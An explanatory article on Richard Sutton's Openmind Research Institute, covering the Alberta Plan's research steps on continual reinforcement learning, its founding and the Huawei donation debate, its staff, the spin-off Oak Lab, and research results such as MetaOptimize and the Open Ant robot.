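# Openmind Research Institute: Richard Sutton's nonprofit for the Alberta Plan

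## The Alberta Plan of 2022, the institute's research agenda

Openmind Research Institute is a small Canadian nonprofit that pays researchers to do open basic research on AI agents that keep learning from their own experience. Richard Sutton, Joseph Modayil and Randy Goebel launched it in Edmonton in November 2023. Sutton, a professor of computing science at the University of Alberta, co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning and received the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Modayil is a reinforcement learning researcher who has published with Sutton since at least 2011.

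Before the institute existed, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) set out its research agenda in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, a program for the next five to ten years aimed at understanding intelligence rather than at applications. Sutton spoke the following spring about starting a nonprofit, and Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) reported that the nonprofit's purpose was to carry out the plan. The plan has about eleven pages of text, and Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski call it a draft that they expect to keep editing.

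### Reward, value and learning that never stops

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At short intervals, the learner, or agent, sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a reward. The observation usually reveals only part of the situation, and the reward is a single number. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time.

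A robot vacuum cleaner might earn a point for each gram of dirt and lose fifty if its battery dies in the middle of the floor. Driving back to the charger earns nothing immediately, so the robot will learn to do it only if it can estimate what comes later. That estimate is the value function, a learned prediction of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. With the battery at 5%, "keep cleaning" has a low value and "head for the charger" a higher one, even though the robot hasn't yet gained or lost anything.

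Most systems of this kind learn for a while and then stop. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) calls this practice "train-then-fix" and includes among its examples some of the field's best-known successes, such as AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Continual learning has no such cut-off. Researchers in Sutton's circle often describe the difference in terms of design time, before a system goes into regular use, and run time, while it is in regular use. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026), a robotics paper co-written by Modayil, gives overheating as an example of something designers find hard to simulate. A robot that can learn at run time may still be able to adjust to it.

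### What the plan rules out

The Alberta Plan commits to agents that learn only from ordinary experience, meaning the stream of observations, actions and rewards, without special training sets, human helpers or access to the environment's inner workings. Sutton and his co-authors grant that human knowledge can improve an AI, but they object that it doesn't scale with computing power, as Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson".

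The Alberta Plan also calls for temporal uniformity, which means that the algorithms treat every time step alike. If the agent learns, plans or invents new concepts, it does so on every step. An agent that slows its learning about a part of the world that looks stable must be able to speed up again when that part changes. Sutton and his colleagues say they follow this rule partly to limit the number of designs to consider, and they admit that there may be good reasons to break it.

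The plan's next commitment is to treat computation as limited. Computers keep getting faster, but their speed is always finite, which affects small decisions as well as large ones. A short time step lets the agent react quickly but leaves less time to find the best action. The agent may therefore take a provisional action while it keeps planning, much as a chess player makes a waiting move. Finally, the environment may contain other agents, who cooperate or compete and change their behavior in response to the agent. These can include people, such as the wearer of a prosthetic arm that learns.

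Most of what the Alberta Plan excludes follows from two of its principles, ordinary experience and temporal uniformity. Together they rule out labeled datasets and a separate training phase, which are much of standard machine learning practice.

### The base agent

The design at the center of the plan has four parts. Perception uses the latest observation and the last action to update the state, the agent's running summary of its past. For the vacuum cleaner, the state has to include which rooms are already clean as well as what the latest picture of the carpet shows. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. An agent has one main policy for obtaining reward and may have others for different goals. Each policy has a value function, which evaluates how things are going and supplies the signal for improving the policy.

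The last part is a world model, called a "transition model" in the plan. It predicts the next state and reward from a state and an action. To plan, the agent uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, scores those results with its value functions and adjusts its policies, without actually taking those actions. Planning runs in the background whenever there is time, while the other parts must run on every step.

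"The Alberta Plan" describes perception as the least understood part, because people designed most of the working examples by hand, such as keeping the last four frames of an Atari game. It also says it is unclear how to plan well with a model that is only approximately right.

### Steps 1 and 2: learning and finding features

Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022), an account of a talk at the University of Alberta, reports that Sutton called the plan a retreat. The idea is to take each problem back to the simplest setting in which it arises, solve it fully there, and only then generalize. Step 1 takes this about as far as it can go. There are no actions and no rewards. The learner receives an endless series of examples, each a list of numbers (the features, *x*) paired with a target number *y\**, and predicts the target with a weighted sum, *y = w·x +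 b*. After each example every weight moves a little:

*wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ (y\* − y) x̃ᵢ*

Here *y\* − y* is the error and *x̃ᵢ* is the feature after rescaling by running estimates of its mean and spread. The step size, *αᵢ*, sets how much a new observation changes the learner's current weight for that feature. The true weights drift over time, so the learner can't settle on final values.

The problem with step sizes appears even when a learner estimates a single number, using the rule new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (observation − old estimate). If *α* is 1/*n* at the *n*th observation, the estimate is the plain average of everything so far, which works well for a quantity that never changes. But if the learner sees 1,000 observations of 0 and the target then jumps to 1 and stays there, the average after ten more observations is only 10/1,010, or about 0.01. The step size has shrunk to about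 a thousandth, and the estimate doesn't reach 0.65 until the learner has seen about 1,860 observations of 1. With a fixed step size of 0.1, each observation closes a tenth of the remaining gap. After ten observations the gap is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the estimate is already about 0.65.

But a learner with a fixed step size never stops reacting to noise. If the true value doesn't change, a step size of 0.1 gives an estimate about as accurate as a plain average of 19 observations, even after the learner has had a million. So the right step size depends on how noisy the signal is and how fast it drifts, and both can differ from one feature to the next.

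Step 1 calls for an algorithm that uses experience to set a separate step size for each weight, instead of having an expert tune one step size for the whole system. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Relevant features should end up with large step sizes and irrelevant features with small ones. Sutton published an algorithm of this kind, IDBD, in 1992, but the 2022 plan still listed basic questions about the linear case as unanswered.

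In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a neural network learns new ones, "totally curable", and named step sizes as the first part of the cure. If most weights have tiny step sizes, a new example can't change them much. Javed, a former PhD student of Sutton's, said developers probably couldn't add this to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch.

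In Step 2 the learner must also build new features by combining old ones, with fixed resources. The likely method is to generate candidates, test them and discard the worst. This is hard because a new feature takes time to become useful and may replace an older one that would have been useful later. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this step is "almost the most important", since continual learning in deep networks would make everything after it possible. Loss of plasticity, the decline in a network's ability to learn new things after long training, is an obstacle at this step.

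### Steps 3 to 9: prediction, control and planning

From Step 3 on, the examples arrive as a stream in which each moment depends on the ones before it, so the learner has to construct its own state. It also learns general value functions, which predict signals other than reward, such as how often the vacuum cleaner will bump into something if it keeps going straight. In a life without end, total reward can grow without limit, which makes it hard to rank two policies whose totals are both infinite. In Step 5, the agent therefore compares average reward per step, and its value function estimates how much better or worse than that average the near future will be.

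Steps 4 and 6 add control, or choosing actions. The plan uses actor-critic methods, in which a policy (the actor) picks actions and a value function (the critic) evaluates them. Researchers are to begin with "bandits", where the agent only has to choose which of several slot machines to play, then add clues about the situation, then long sequences of decisions. Step 6 is largely about building test problems, because many popular ones are divided into episodes that end and start over, which doesn't suit an agent meant to run continually.

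Step 7 covers planning with average reward, first in worlds small enough to list every state in a table. Step 9 covers the order in which the agent considers imagined situations, which matters a great deal when it has time for only a few.

Step 8 is the first complete prototype. It combines perception, learning and planning, but "The Alberta Plan for AI Research" warns that it may be "not all that impressive". Its world model looks only one time step ahead, so a robot that makes ten decisions a second would have to imagine a chain of 12,000 steps to plan a twenty-minute errand.

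### Steps 10 to 12: the agent sets its own problems

The remedy is for the agent to plan in bigger units that it discovers itself. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), Sutton illustrated this at MIT in May 2026 with a video of a baby going from toy to toy, and described the baby as wondering whether it could make a toy's sound happen again.

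Suppose an agent, like a baby, has a rattle. Its perception has produced a feature that is high whenever the rattle sounds, and the feature ranks as important. The agent sets itself the subtask of reaching a situation where the feature is high. Ordinary reward still counts along the way, so a solution that involves hitting itself on the head is a poor one. By practicing, the agent learns an option, which is a policy together with a rule for when to stop. In this case, the option is to reach for the rattle, grasp it, and shake it until it sounds. The agent then learns a model of the option, which predicts the situation when the option ends and the reward accumulated by then. With this model, it can treat the whole option as a single move when planning. If the sound tends to bring a parent, and parents tend to bring food, the agent can plan to get food in two steps, by shaking the rattle and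 then waiting. With a one-step model, the same plan would have needed hundreds of muscle commands.

The Alberta Plan calls this cycle of SubTask, Option, Model and Planning the STOMP progression, which makes up Step 10. In Step 11, called Oak, the agent also measures how useful each feature, subtask, option and model is, and replaces those that aren't useful enough. If planning never uses the rattle model, the agent removes it, along with the option and subtask behind it. Oak also includes an "option keyboard", which lets the agent combine options the way a pianist plays several notes as a chord.

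In Step 12, a prototype helps another agent, human or artificial, decide faster and better. The Alberta Plan describes first an "exo-cerebellum" that mostly supplies predictions, and later an "exo-cortex" that also forms policies and plans. It acknowledges that these last steps are the least concrete.

### The big world hypothesis

Javed and Sutton justify learning at run time with the big world hypothesis, which they published in 2024. It holds that in many decision problems, the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. In an earlier talk, summarized in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), Javed explained that such an agent can't represent the best policy even with infinite data. More training beforehand therefore doesn't overcome the agent's limited capacity.

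The agent therefore has to use an approximation, and one that fits its current surroundings will serve it better than one spread thinly over the whole world. When its surroundings change, the agent has to refit the approximation, even if the world itself stays the same. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 paper, makes this point, following a 2007 argument by Sutton and others. Similarly, a traveler with paper for only one street map should redraw it on arriving in each town, even if the towns themselves never change.

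Bigger computers don't obviously solve the problem, because the world contains other minds. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the two largest systems in the world could not fully model each other. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) try to formalize the claim. They treat the agent as a program running inside its environment, like a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, and prove that its capacity always constrains it, however large it is. This is convincing, but it doesn't show that the part of the world the agent can't model matters for its task. Their measure of success, "interactivity", is in practice how much an agent reduces its prediction error by continuing to learn rather than stopping, so an agent that has stopped scores badly more or less by definition. Behdin and colleagues, who firmly support continual learning, concede that a checkers program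 that has solved the game has nothing left to learn.

Some researchers doubt the premise. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and others, which holds that large models converge on a shared picture of reality. If that is right, an agent trained in a rich enough simulation might learn the rules that generate the real world and cope there immediately. I don't think this argument is enough by itself, because an agent could know the laws of physics and still not know what is in the next room.

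A harder objection is that the agent must keep adapting but doesn't have to change its weights to do so. It could write down what it finds out and read the notes when it needs them. The LessWrong essay *When Memories Get Good* argues that context plus memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field now largely treats continual learning in language models as a matter of managing context.

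Javed replies that notes aren't enough for everything. Some people lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. This example supports his point well for motor skills, but less well for facts that fit in a sentence. The big world hypothesis can't settle the matter, because it implies that an agent should keep adapting, but not where it should store the changes or how often it should make them.

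Behdin and colleagues report that the developers of Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers, retrain it on users' reactions in cycles of one and a half to two hours. They also report that one such model made 21% fewer suggestions, while users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The tool's weights change during use, but in batches that pool many people's data, very unlike an agent that learns at every time step from its own experience alone.

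### OaK, the 2025 version

Sutton developed the later steps into a fuller design called OaK, for "options and knowledge". Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarizes a talk in which he presented it. All of OaK's components learn continually. Every weight has its own step size, as in Step 1, and the agent tunes the step sizes by "online cross-validation". Roughly, the agent tests its current weights on each new example before training on it, and adjusts the step sizes in the direction that would have improved the test result.

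OaK's biggest change from the 2022 plan is at the start of the STOMP cycle. In the original Step 10, the cycle begins with features that already rank highly. OaK adds feature construction as the first of five stages, and the cycle is renamed FC-STOMP. New features lead to new subtasks, options and models, and the agent can build further features from the ones it has. An agent that started with "the rattle is sounding" might get to "someone is coming" and later to something like "asking for help", without a designer supplying any of them. Sutton calls this open-ended abstraction. He thinks the core of such a mind could fit in about five pages of code.

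Nobody has built OaK, Step 11 of the plan, at scale. The Tech reports that Sutton said in the MIT lecture that OaK needs reliable continual learning, which the field has needed for forty years, and that "we don't have it yet". He gave this as the main reason he had no large examples to show, though he saw solutions taking shape. For now, Step 11 is held up by the unsolved continual learning problems in Steps 1 and 2.

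## Founding, money and people, 2023 to 2026

### From DeepMind to a nonprofit

Openmind grew out of the closing of the Edmonton branch of DeepMind, an AI subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In 2017 Alphabet had hired Sutton and two of his Alberta colleagues, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, to head the branch, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia. Sutton had been in Edmonton since 2003, when the University of Alberta hired him. He told Sequoia Capital that he had cancer at the time and had expected to die of it, but was in another remission and thought he "might as well" look for a new job.

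Alphabet closed DeepMind's Edmonton branch in January 2023, while cutting 12,000 jobs worldwide. Snyder (2023), in *AI pioneer eyes new Alberta-based venture after parting ways with Google's DeepMind*, reported that 27 people worked there and that DeepMind offered to keep the researchers if they moved to another office. Sutton stayed in Edmonton and remained a professor. He wanted to run a small independent research group built around the Alberta Plan but hadn't decided whether it would be a nonprofit or a startup. "At DeepMind we weren't entirely our own masters," he told Snyder. He also said Google's interest in large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots, had been growing even before ChatGPT appeared. He didn't think these models were the best route to fundamental progress.

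Within days of the DeepMind news, Edmonton's Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), where Sutton is chief scientific advisor, announced $30 million to help it and the university hire 20 professors. Those posts were for applying AI to fields such as food security, biotech and energy, while Sutton wanted money for basic research.

Sutton pitched the new group on May 26, 2023, in the closing keynote of Amii's Upper Bound conference. It would be a network of researchers paid by donors, whom he was seeking in Alberta and beyond. Taproot Edmonton reports that he described the goal as "Agent AI", which learns and adapts from experience. He contrasted it with "Tool AI" such as ChatGPT, which he considers powerful only when a person uses it. Two former DeepMind colleagues, Joseph Modayil and Melanie Marvin, had signed up. In June, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton announces new venture Open Mind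 Research* (Golob, 2023) described a team of three, with Modayil as research scientist and Marvin in charge of operations. They planned to launch in October.

Before they did, Sutton took another job, joining Keen Technologies in September. The startup was founded by the programmer John Carmack, who had until recently been a consulting chief technology officer at Meta. Amii presented the partnership as a way to bring more urgency to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Keen had already raised $20 million, at least four times what Openmind would start with, from investors who included Sequoia Capital and Tobi Lütke, the founder of Shopify.

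### The launch and the Huawei gift

Openmind opened on November 24, 2023, about a month late, with a weekend retreat in Banff. Its first known donor was Huawei Canada, the Chinese telecommunications company's Canadian arm, which gave $4.8 million. The most detailed account is China Watch Canada's *Prominent AI researcher launches new Alberta lab with funding from Huawei* (2023), a blog's rough copy of a Globe and Mail story. Two news digests, Academica's *UAlberta professor launches Openmind Research Institute with Huawei funding* and The Peak, give the same figure, but both drew on the Globe, so they don't confirm it independently.

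None of the three gives a currency or a period. A Canadian newspaper writing about a Canadian subsidiary probably meant Canadian dollars. If it meant US dollars, the gift was worth about a third more. The period matters more. Over three years, $4.8 million is $1.6 million a year, which could comfortably support a small research group. Over ten years, it is $480,000 a year, or a few salaries.

### How the institute chooses and pays researchers

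Openmind has no teaching program. It pays Research Fellows to carry out projects they propose. At launch, it planned to have the fellows selected by a committee that included Bowling and Pilarski, who wrote the Alberta Plan with Sutton. According to a background document Sutton gave the Globe, the institute would set its research program independently of its donors.

That arrangement keeps donors out of the choice of projects, but it gives the people who wrote the plan a large say in who receives money. A researcher who thought the plan was wrong from Step 1 would have to persuade them. On its website, Openmind Research Institute calls the plan a starting point and says it expects to depart from it as new evidence comes in. Its research questions include how minds can learn in real time and change their own internal structure, and how artificial and human minds can live and work together.

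The institute publishes its results, such as papers and open-source code, without intellectual property restrictions. Anyone can build on the work, including a donor's competitors. Sutton thinks intellectual property in computing makes researchers spend time and money on lawyers without advancing the research. Huawei didn't ask for any rights, and Sutton told the Globe he was a little surprised that the company would support something so open without trying to control it.

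### Ottawa's rules and the critics

Huawei would have had more trouble giving the money to a university. In 2021 the federal government began restricting funds for university research with partners tied to countries it considers security risks, including China. Alberta adopted similar limits for sensitive research. AI is an especially sensitive field because it has military uses. In 2022 Canada also banned Huawei equipment from its 5G networks over fears that the Chinese government could use the company for spying, a possibility Huawei has long denied.

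By the time Sutton was looking for donors, some Canadian universities were already distancing themselves from Huawei. The University of Waterloo cut its ties with the company in the spring of 2023. According to University Affairs' *Headlines for May 4, 2023*, it cited the government's mandatory risk assessments, which were meant to protect intellectual property from authoritarian governments. The Deep Dive reported that the decision would affect dozens of projects and a joint laboratory that had opened in 2018 with $6.5 million from Huawei. The University of Toronto stopped signing or renewing agreements with the company that April, according to The Logic's *Some Canadian universities disengaging from Huawei research*. Other universities kept their partnerships.

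The restrictions didn't stop Huawei from working directly with individual researchers, and Openmind isn't a university. Margaret McCuaig-Johnston, a senior fellow at the University of Ottawa's Institute for Science, Society and Policy, told the Globe that companies with links to the Chinese military would look for ways around the rules, including paying researchers outside academic institutions, and that Huawei appeared to be doing that with the gift.

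She was right that Huawei paid for AI research led by University of Alberta professors without going through the university. Whether this defeated the purpose of the rules depends on what they were supposed to protect. If they were meant to stop Huawei from getting patents and secrets that Canadian taxpayers had paid for, the gift did little harm, because Openmind has neither and Huawei could have read its papers for free. But the gift did work against the rules if their aim was to keep the company away from Canada's AI researchers.

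Jim Hinton, a patent lawyer in Waterloo and a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, was more concerned with the second kind of harm. He argued that even a gift with few conditions gives the donor soft power, because the donor decides whether to give more. He also thought Huawei would be better placed to work with Openmind's researchers later. And he doubted that open publication would benefit everyone equally, since large foreign companies are often better equipped than Canadian ones to turn published research into products.

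Openmind's background document supports part of Hinton's case. It described the institute's researchers as natural founders of startups. They would have no legal duty to work with donors, but the document said they probably would, because the two sides would know and trust each other. This gives donors an advantage over companies that only read the papers.

Sutton responded that the arrangement was good for everyone involved. He already had a long relationship with Huawei in Alberta, and The Peak quotes him as hoping the gift would "be an example of how things could be really good". Academica described the institute as "adamant" that Huawei couldn't influence its research. Sutton said Openmind would turn down further money if the company tried. He was also open to other donors, and anyone uncomfortable with Huawei's involvement could give to his university laboratory instead.

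The promise to refuse money is a reasonable defense against a donor who asks for a particular result. It is weaker against the influence Hinton had in mind, because a researcher who hopes for another grant may avoid annoying the donor without being asked. Refusing is also harder for an institute with no other large donor. Still, both critics spoke when Openmind had barely opened, so they were warning about what might happen, and neither pointed to a project that Huawei had changed.

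Openmind's website invites donations but names no donors, so it doesn't show whether Huawei has given more since 2023 or who else has funded the work.

### The people

The first board members were Sutton, Modayil and Randy Goebel, a computing science professor at the University of Alberta. Modayil was also research director.

By March 2026, the institute's website listed ten people. Modayil was now president as well as research director. Allen Lau and Omar Rana were listed as board members. Sutton and Goebel were listed only as founders, so they may have left the board. Lau co-founded the storytelling platform Wattpad and invests in startups through Two Small Fish Ventures. His biography at Creative Destruction Lab, a program for startups, also lists his seat on Openmind's board.

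Donna Wong was operations manager, doing the work Marvin had done in 2023. The four Research Fellows were Kris De Asis, Arsalan Sharifnassab, John Martin and Sorina Lupu, and the institute was taking applications for more. Not counting founders and board members who had no other job there, the institute had six people, compared with 27 at the DeepMind office before it closed.

### Amii, the university and Keen

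Openmind is a nonprofit corporation registered in Canada, separate from Sutton's other employers. A 2024 version of *Richard S. Sutton*, his profile on Amii's website, separately lists his positions as Amii's chief scientific advisor, a professor at the University of Alberta, a research scientist at Keen and the founder of Openmind.

Openmind's closest ties to the university are personal. Sutton and Goebel were professors there when they founded the institute, and so were Bowling and Pilarski when Openmind named them to its selection committee. This overlap is part of why the Huawei gift drew attention. Openmind is legally separate from the university, so the rules for universities do not apply to it.

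Openmind's main links to Amii are Sutton himself and the conference where he announced the nonprofit. He also linked Openmind to Keen, a private company with its own investors. Because Sutton worked at all of these places, Modayil's two titles are probably a better guide than Sutton's fame to who runs Openmind day to day.

The institute's activities have also extended to Malaysia, with the launch of AI Malaysia in 2025 and a winter school in January 2026.

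### Oak Lab

On July 13, 2026, Sutton announced that he was leaving Keen to start a company called Oak Lab with his Keen colleague Javed. The company is in Toronto, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. Sutton praised Carmack and called Oak Lab "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence", according to The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026). But he called today's methods of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies nearly all current AI, "weak and inefficient" and wanted them thoroughly reworked.

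Oak Lab's first research post returns to the step-size problem in Step 1 of the Alberta Plan. Suppose a network receives ten signals that help it predict something and a thousand that are pure noise. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, spreads the correction for each error over all the weights, so the network keeps adjusting to the noise. Sutton and Javed's algorithm, NetworkIDBD, extends Sutton's IDBD to neural networks and learns which signals are useful for the prediction. The Next Web reports that in their tests it found the real pattern where the standard method failed because of the noise. The algorithm learns from data as it arrives, without storing or replaying it.

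Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. If the agent made ten decisions a second and updated every parameter each time, it would have two trillionths of a joule for each update. Fetching a number from a computer's main memory usually takes more energy than that. The company would need very different hardware, or an agent that neither reads nor updates most of its parameters at any moment.

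Sutton said in the Sequoia Capital interview that he had talked to his hosts that same day about investing in the startup. Sequoia had been one of Keen's first backers.

The new company, Oak Lab, is both an ally and a possible rival to Openmind. It shares the institute's scientific aims, and its name recalls Sutton's OaK design. But Openmind's promise to make no intellectual property claims doesn't bind Oak Lab, which also needs some of the few people who know this unusual area of reinforcement learning.

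In 2023, Openmind predicted that its researchers would found startups. Oak Lab doesn't quite fit that prediction, since Sutton and Javed came to it from Keen, and Javed wasn't on the March 2026 list of fellows. The Next Web's report on Oak Lab doesn't mention Openmind. It is unclear how involved Sutton, Openmind's founder, still is in the institute's work.

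## Research results since 2024 and the dispute over large language models

Sutton was still publishing under Openmind's name in April 2026, three months before he announced Oak Lab. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) lists him at both the University of Alberta and the institute. Two of the Research Fellows, Arsalan Sharifnassab and Kris De Asis, gave Openmind as their only affiliation.

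Two other papers carry the institute's name. *MetaOptimize* (Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Sutton, 2024) presents a method for adjusting step sizes. Sharifnassab listed both Openmind and the university as affiliations, while Sutton listed only the university. The robotics paper by Lupu and colleagues, who thank Openmind for funding, has the closest link to the institute. Four of its seven authors worked there. The same people produced much of the related research under the name of the university, DeepMind or Amii, so crediting all of it to Openmind would greatly overstate the output of a very small institute.

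### Why standard training methods choose bad step sizes

Step 1 of the Alberta Plan calls for a learner that sets its own step sizes. In *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024), Degris, Javed and colleagues used a tiny example to show that Adam and RMSProp, the standard methods for training neural networks, don't solve this problem, even though they give each weight its own step size. The researchers worked at DeepMind and the University of Alberta, and the paper doesn't mention Openmind.

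In their example, a learner predicts a number from two random inputs. The true weight of the first input is always 0, while the true weight of the second is either 1 or −1 and has an even chance of flipping every 20 steps. The learner should ignore the first input and track the second input's changing weight, so the best step sizes are 0 for the first and about 0.33 for the second. RMSProp divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent corrections. Because the two inputs vary equally and share the same prediction error, their corrections are about the same size, and RMSProp raises or lowers both step sizes together. In two of the three runs shown, it finished farther from the best pair than it started. Adam behaved similarly.

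IDBD, Sutton's algorithm from 1992, looks at whether the corrections agree with one another:

*βᵢ ← βᵢ + θ δ xᵢ hᵢ*, with step size *αᵢ = e^βᵢ*

Here *δ* is the prediction error, *xᵢ* is the input, *hᵢ* is a fading record of recent corrections to that weight, and *θ* sets how fast the step sizes change. If a weight lags behind a moving target, its corrections keep the same sign and its step size grows. The step size shrinks if the corrections switch sign back and forth, as they do when they only reflect noise. In a larger version with 20 inputs, IDBD did as well as a learner set up in advance to leave the right weights unchanged. Adam and RMSProp did slightly worse than a plain method with one step size for all weights.

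RMSProp can even change the step size in the wrong direction. Suppose the learner tracks a single drifting number through noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the number typically drifts by 0.1 per step, the best step size is about 0.10, and if it drifts by 3, the best is about 0.91. Faster drift causes bigger errors, and RMSProp responds to bigger errors by cutting the step size.

These are toy problems, built so that the inputs have the same scale. In a large network the scales can differ widely, and the standard methods help there. IDBD also has a setting that is hard to tune, *θ*, whose best value shifted by five orders of magnitude when Degris and colleagues changed the size of the target weights from 0.1 to 10. They left the use of IDBD in deep networks as an open question.

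### From toy problems to deep networks

MetaOptimize extends IDBD's approach to almost any common training method, including Adam. It evaluates a step size by its effect on all later errors, giving less weight to distant ones. Computing this effect exactly would require knowing future errors, so when an error arrives, the algorithm instead estimates how earlier step-size choices contributed to it and adjusts the current step size accordingly.

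On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small labeled images, every reported version of MetaOptimize beat the same training method with a well-tuned fixed step size, even when starting with step sizes ten to a hundred times too small. On a language model trained on simple children's stories, it beat four other automatic methods but did not beat a carefully tuned schedule within 30,000 training steps. Each step took 13% longer than with a standard version of Adam, and 44% longer on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The extra time is worthwhile if it saves dozens of trial runs, but not if someone already knows a good schedule.

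Sharifnassab and colleagues designed the method mainly for continual learning but tested it only on data that didn't change over time. Giving different parts of the network their own step sizes did not improve results on ImageNet. This counts slightly against the Alberta Plan, which calls for a separate step size for every weight.

The 2026 paper on intentional updates addresses a different weakness. A step size controls how far the weights move, but the change in the prediction is what matters. Suppose an agent predicts 10 when the target is 14, and an update should close a tenth of the gap, moving the prediction to 10.4. If the prediction is one weight times a feature with a value of 2, a step size of 0.025 does this. If the feature's value is 20, the same step size moves the prediction to 50.

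Sharifnassab and colleagues therefore choose the change they want first and then solve for the step size:

*α = η / ‖∇V‖²*

In this formula, *η* is the fraction of the error to remove and *∇V* measures how sensitive the prediction is to each weight. When the feature is 20, the step size drops to 0.00025 and the prediction again moves to 10.4. The formula is only approximate in a deep network, but in tests on simulated robots, 98% of updates changed the value prediction by 0.88 to 1.07 times the intended amount.

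This control matters most for a "streaming" agent, which learns from each moment once and then discards it. Most deep reinforcement learning systems store their experience and average over many old moments, which smooths out bad updates. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the new method scored 5,513 on average, against 4,898 for StreamAC, an earlier streaming method. When the researchers removed the automatic rescaling of rewards, the new method scored 5,423 and StreamAC scored 558. The second gap is more impressive because an agent in an unfamiliar world can't know in advance how large its rewards will be. Each update also needs less than a hundredth of the computation of an update in Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a popular method that relies on stored experience.

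People still have to choose *η*. One setting worked on most tasks, but learning to turn an object with a simulated finger was unstable until the researchers reduced *η*. They suggest using methods like IDBD to adjust *η* during learning, but haven't done so yet.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning anything new. The best-known demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, which Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and others at the University of Alberta published in *Nature* in 2024. They gave a network a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of pictures apart. Its accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to about 77% on the 2,000th, roughly the level of a simple linear model. They tested the network on each task right after training it on that task, so forgetting doesn't explain the decline.

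Their remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a few of the least useful units to new random weights. A new network has varied units, and ordinary training gradually reduces that variety. In their tests, these resets kept performance from declining. The method closely resembles the generate-and-test process in Step 2 of the Alberta Plan, but it isn't an Openmind result, and an early version of the paper was out before the institute opened.

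### The Open Ant

Openmind itself funded a robot called the Open Ant. It has a round body 15 cm across, four legs and eight motors, and weighs 1.2 kg. Its design copies the simulated Ant, which researchers have used for years. The parts cost about US$2,200, not counting the plastic for 3D printing, and a version with weaker motors costs about US$500. Cables connect the robot to a wall socket and a computer, while an overhead webcam tracks its position.

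The task is to walk back and forth. At each step the reward is the distance the robot has just moved in the current target direction:

*rₜ = (pₜ − pₜ₋₁) · uₜ*

Here *pₜ* is the robot's position and *uₜ* is the target direction. If distance is measured in centimeters, the robot earns one point for each centimeter it moves in the target direction, loses one for each centimeter it moves backward, and earns nothing for moving sideways. When the robot leaves a circle with a radius of 30 cm, the target direction changes to point back to the center. Nobody has to return the robot to a starting position, so it can in principle keep learning forever.

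Lupu and colleagues tested two very different algorithms on the standard robot, running five 80-minute trials of each. The simpler one, SARSA(λ), estimates the value of each available action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. After each move, it compares its estimate for that move with the reward plus its estimate for the next move. It then corrects its estimates, including those for earlier moves, and *λ* controls how far back the corrections reach. In all five trials of SARSA(λ), the robot was walking at 2 to 4 cm/s within about an hour. A leg broke once, and the team fixed it within ten minutes.

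That is slow, and the algorithm had a lot of help. The researchers gave it eight half-second leg movements to choose from, so it only had to learn how to combine them. They also tried 100 combinations of settings in simulation beforehand and picked a fixed step size of 0.0001, although Step 1 of the plan is supposed to make this sort of tuning unnecessary.

SAC, the other algorithm, chose joint positions directly and learned to walk in every trial, on both the standard robot and the cheaper one. The cables caught on the legs more often than with SARSA(λ), partly because the robot moved more, and people had to stop the trial to untangle them. Physical robots had learned to walk before, and Lupu and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which a commercial four-legged robot learned in 20 minutes. Their main contribution is a cheap robot that researchers can repair themselves.

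They also tested how well learning in simulation carries over to the real world. They trained 2,304 policies in simulation, each for the equivalent of about 13 hours, and selected ten with speeds from 13 to 23 cm/s. Each of the ten then controlled the real robot for ten minutes without further learning. All ten walked in the right direction, but the best policy in simulation came sixth on the real robot. The simulator was good enough for training policies that could walk on the real robot, but not for identifying the best one. The exact ranking may be partly due to luck, since there were only ten policies and cables tangled during some of the runs.

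The physical robot also changed in ways the simulator didn't include. Walking wore holes in its feet and ground dust off the fiberboard floor, which altered the grip. These changes illustrate why an agent might need to learn at run time, though an 80-minute trial can't show whether it would keep adapting for months. Performance also sometimes collapsed almost to zero before recovering, and the researchers don't know why.

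Twenty people with limited experience of robotics and reinforcement learning tried the Ant at Openmind's winter school in Malaysia. They worked in five teams with three days of access to the robots, and every team trained a policy in simulation and transferred it to the hardware. However, local students had already built the robots, and the task was ordinary forward walking with restarts. The trial showed that beginners can use the Ant, but not that it is easier to use than the alternatives, because no other robot was tested.

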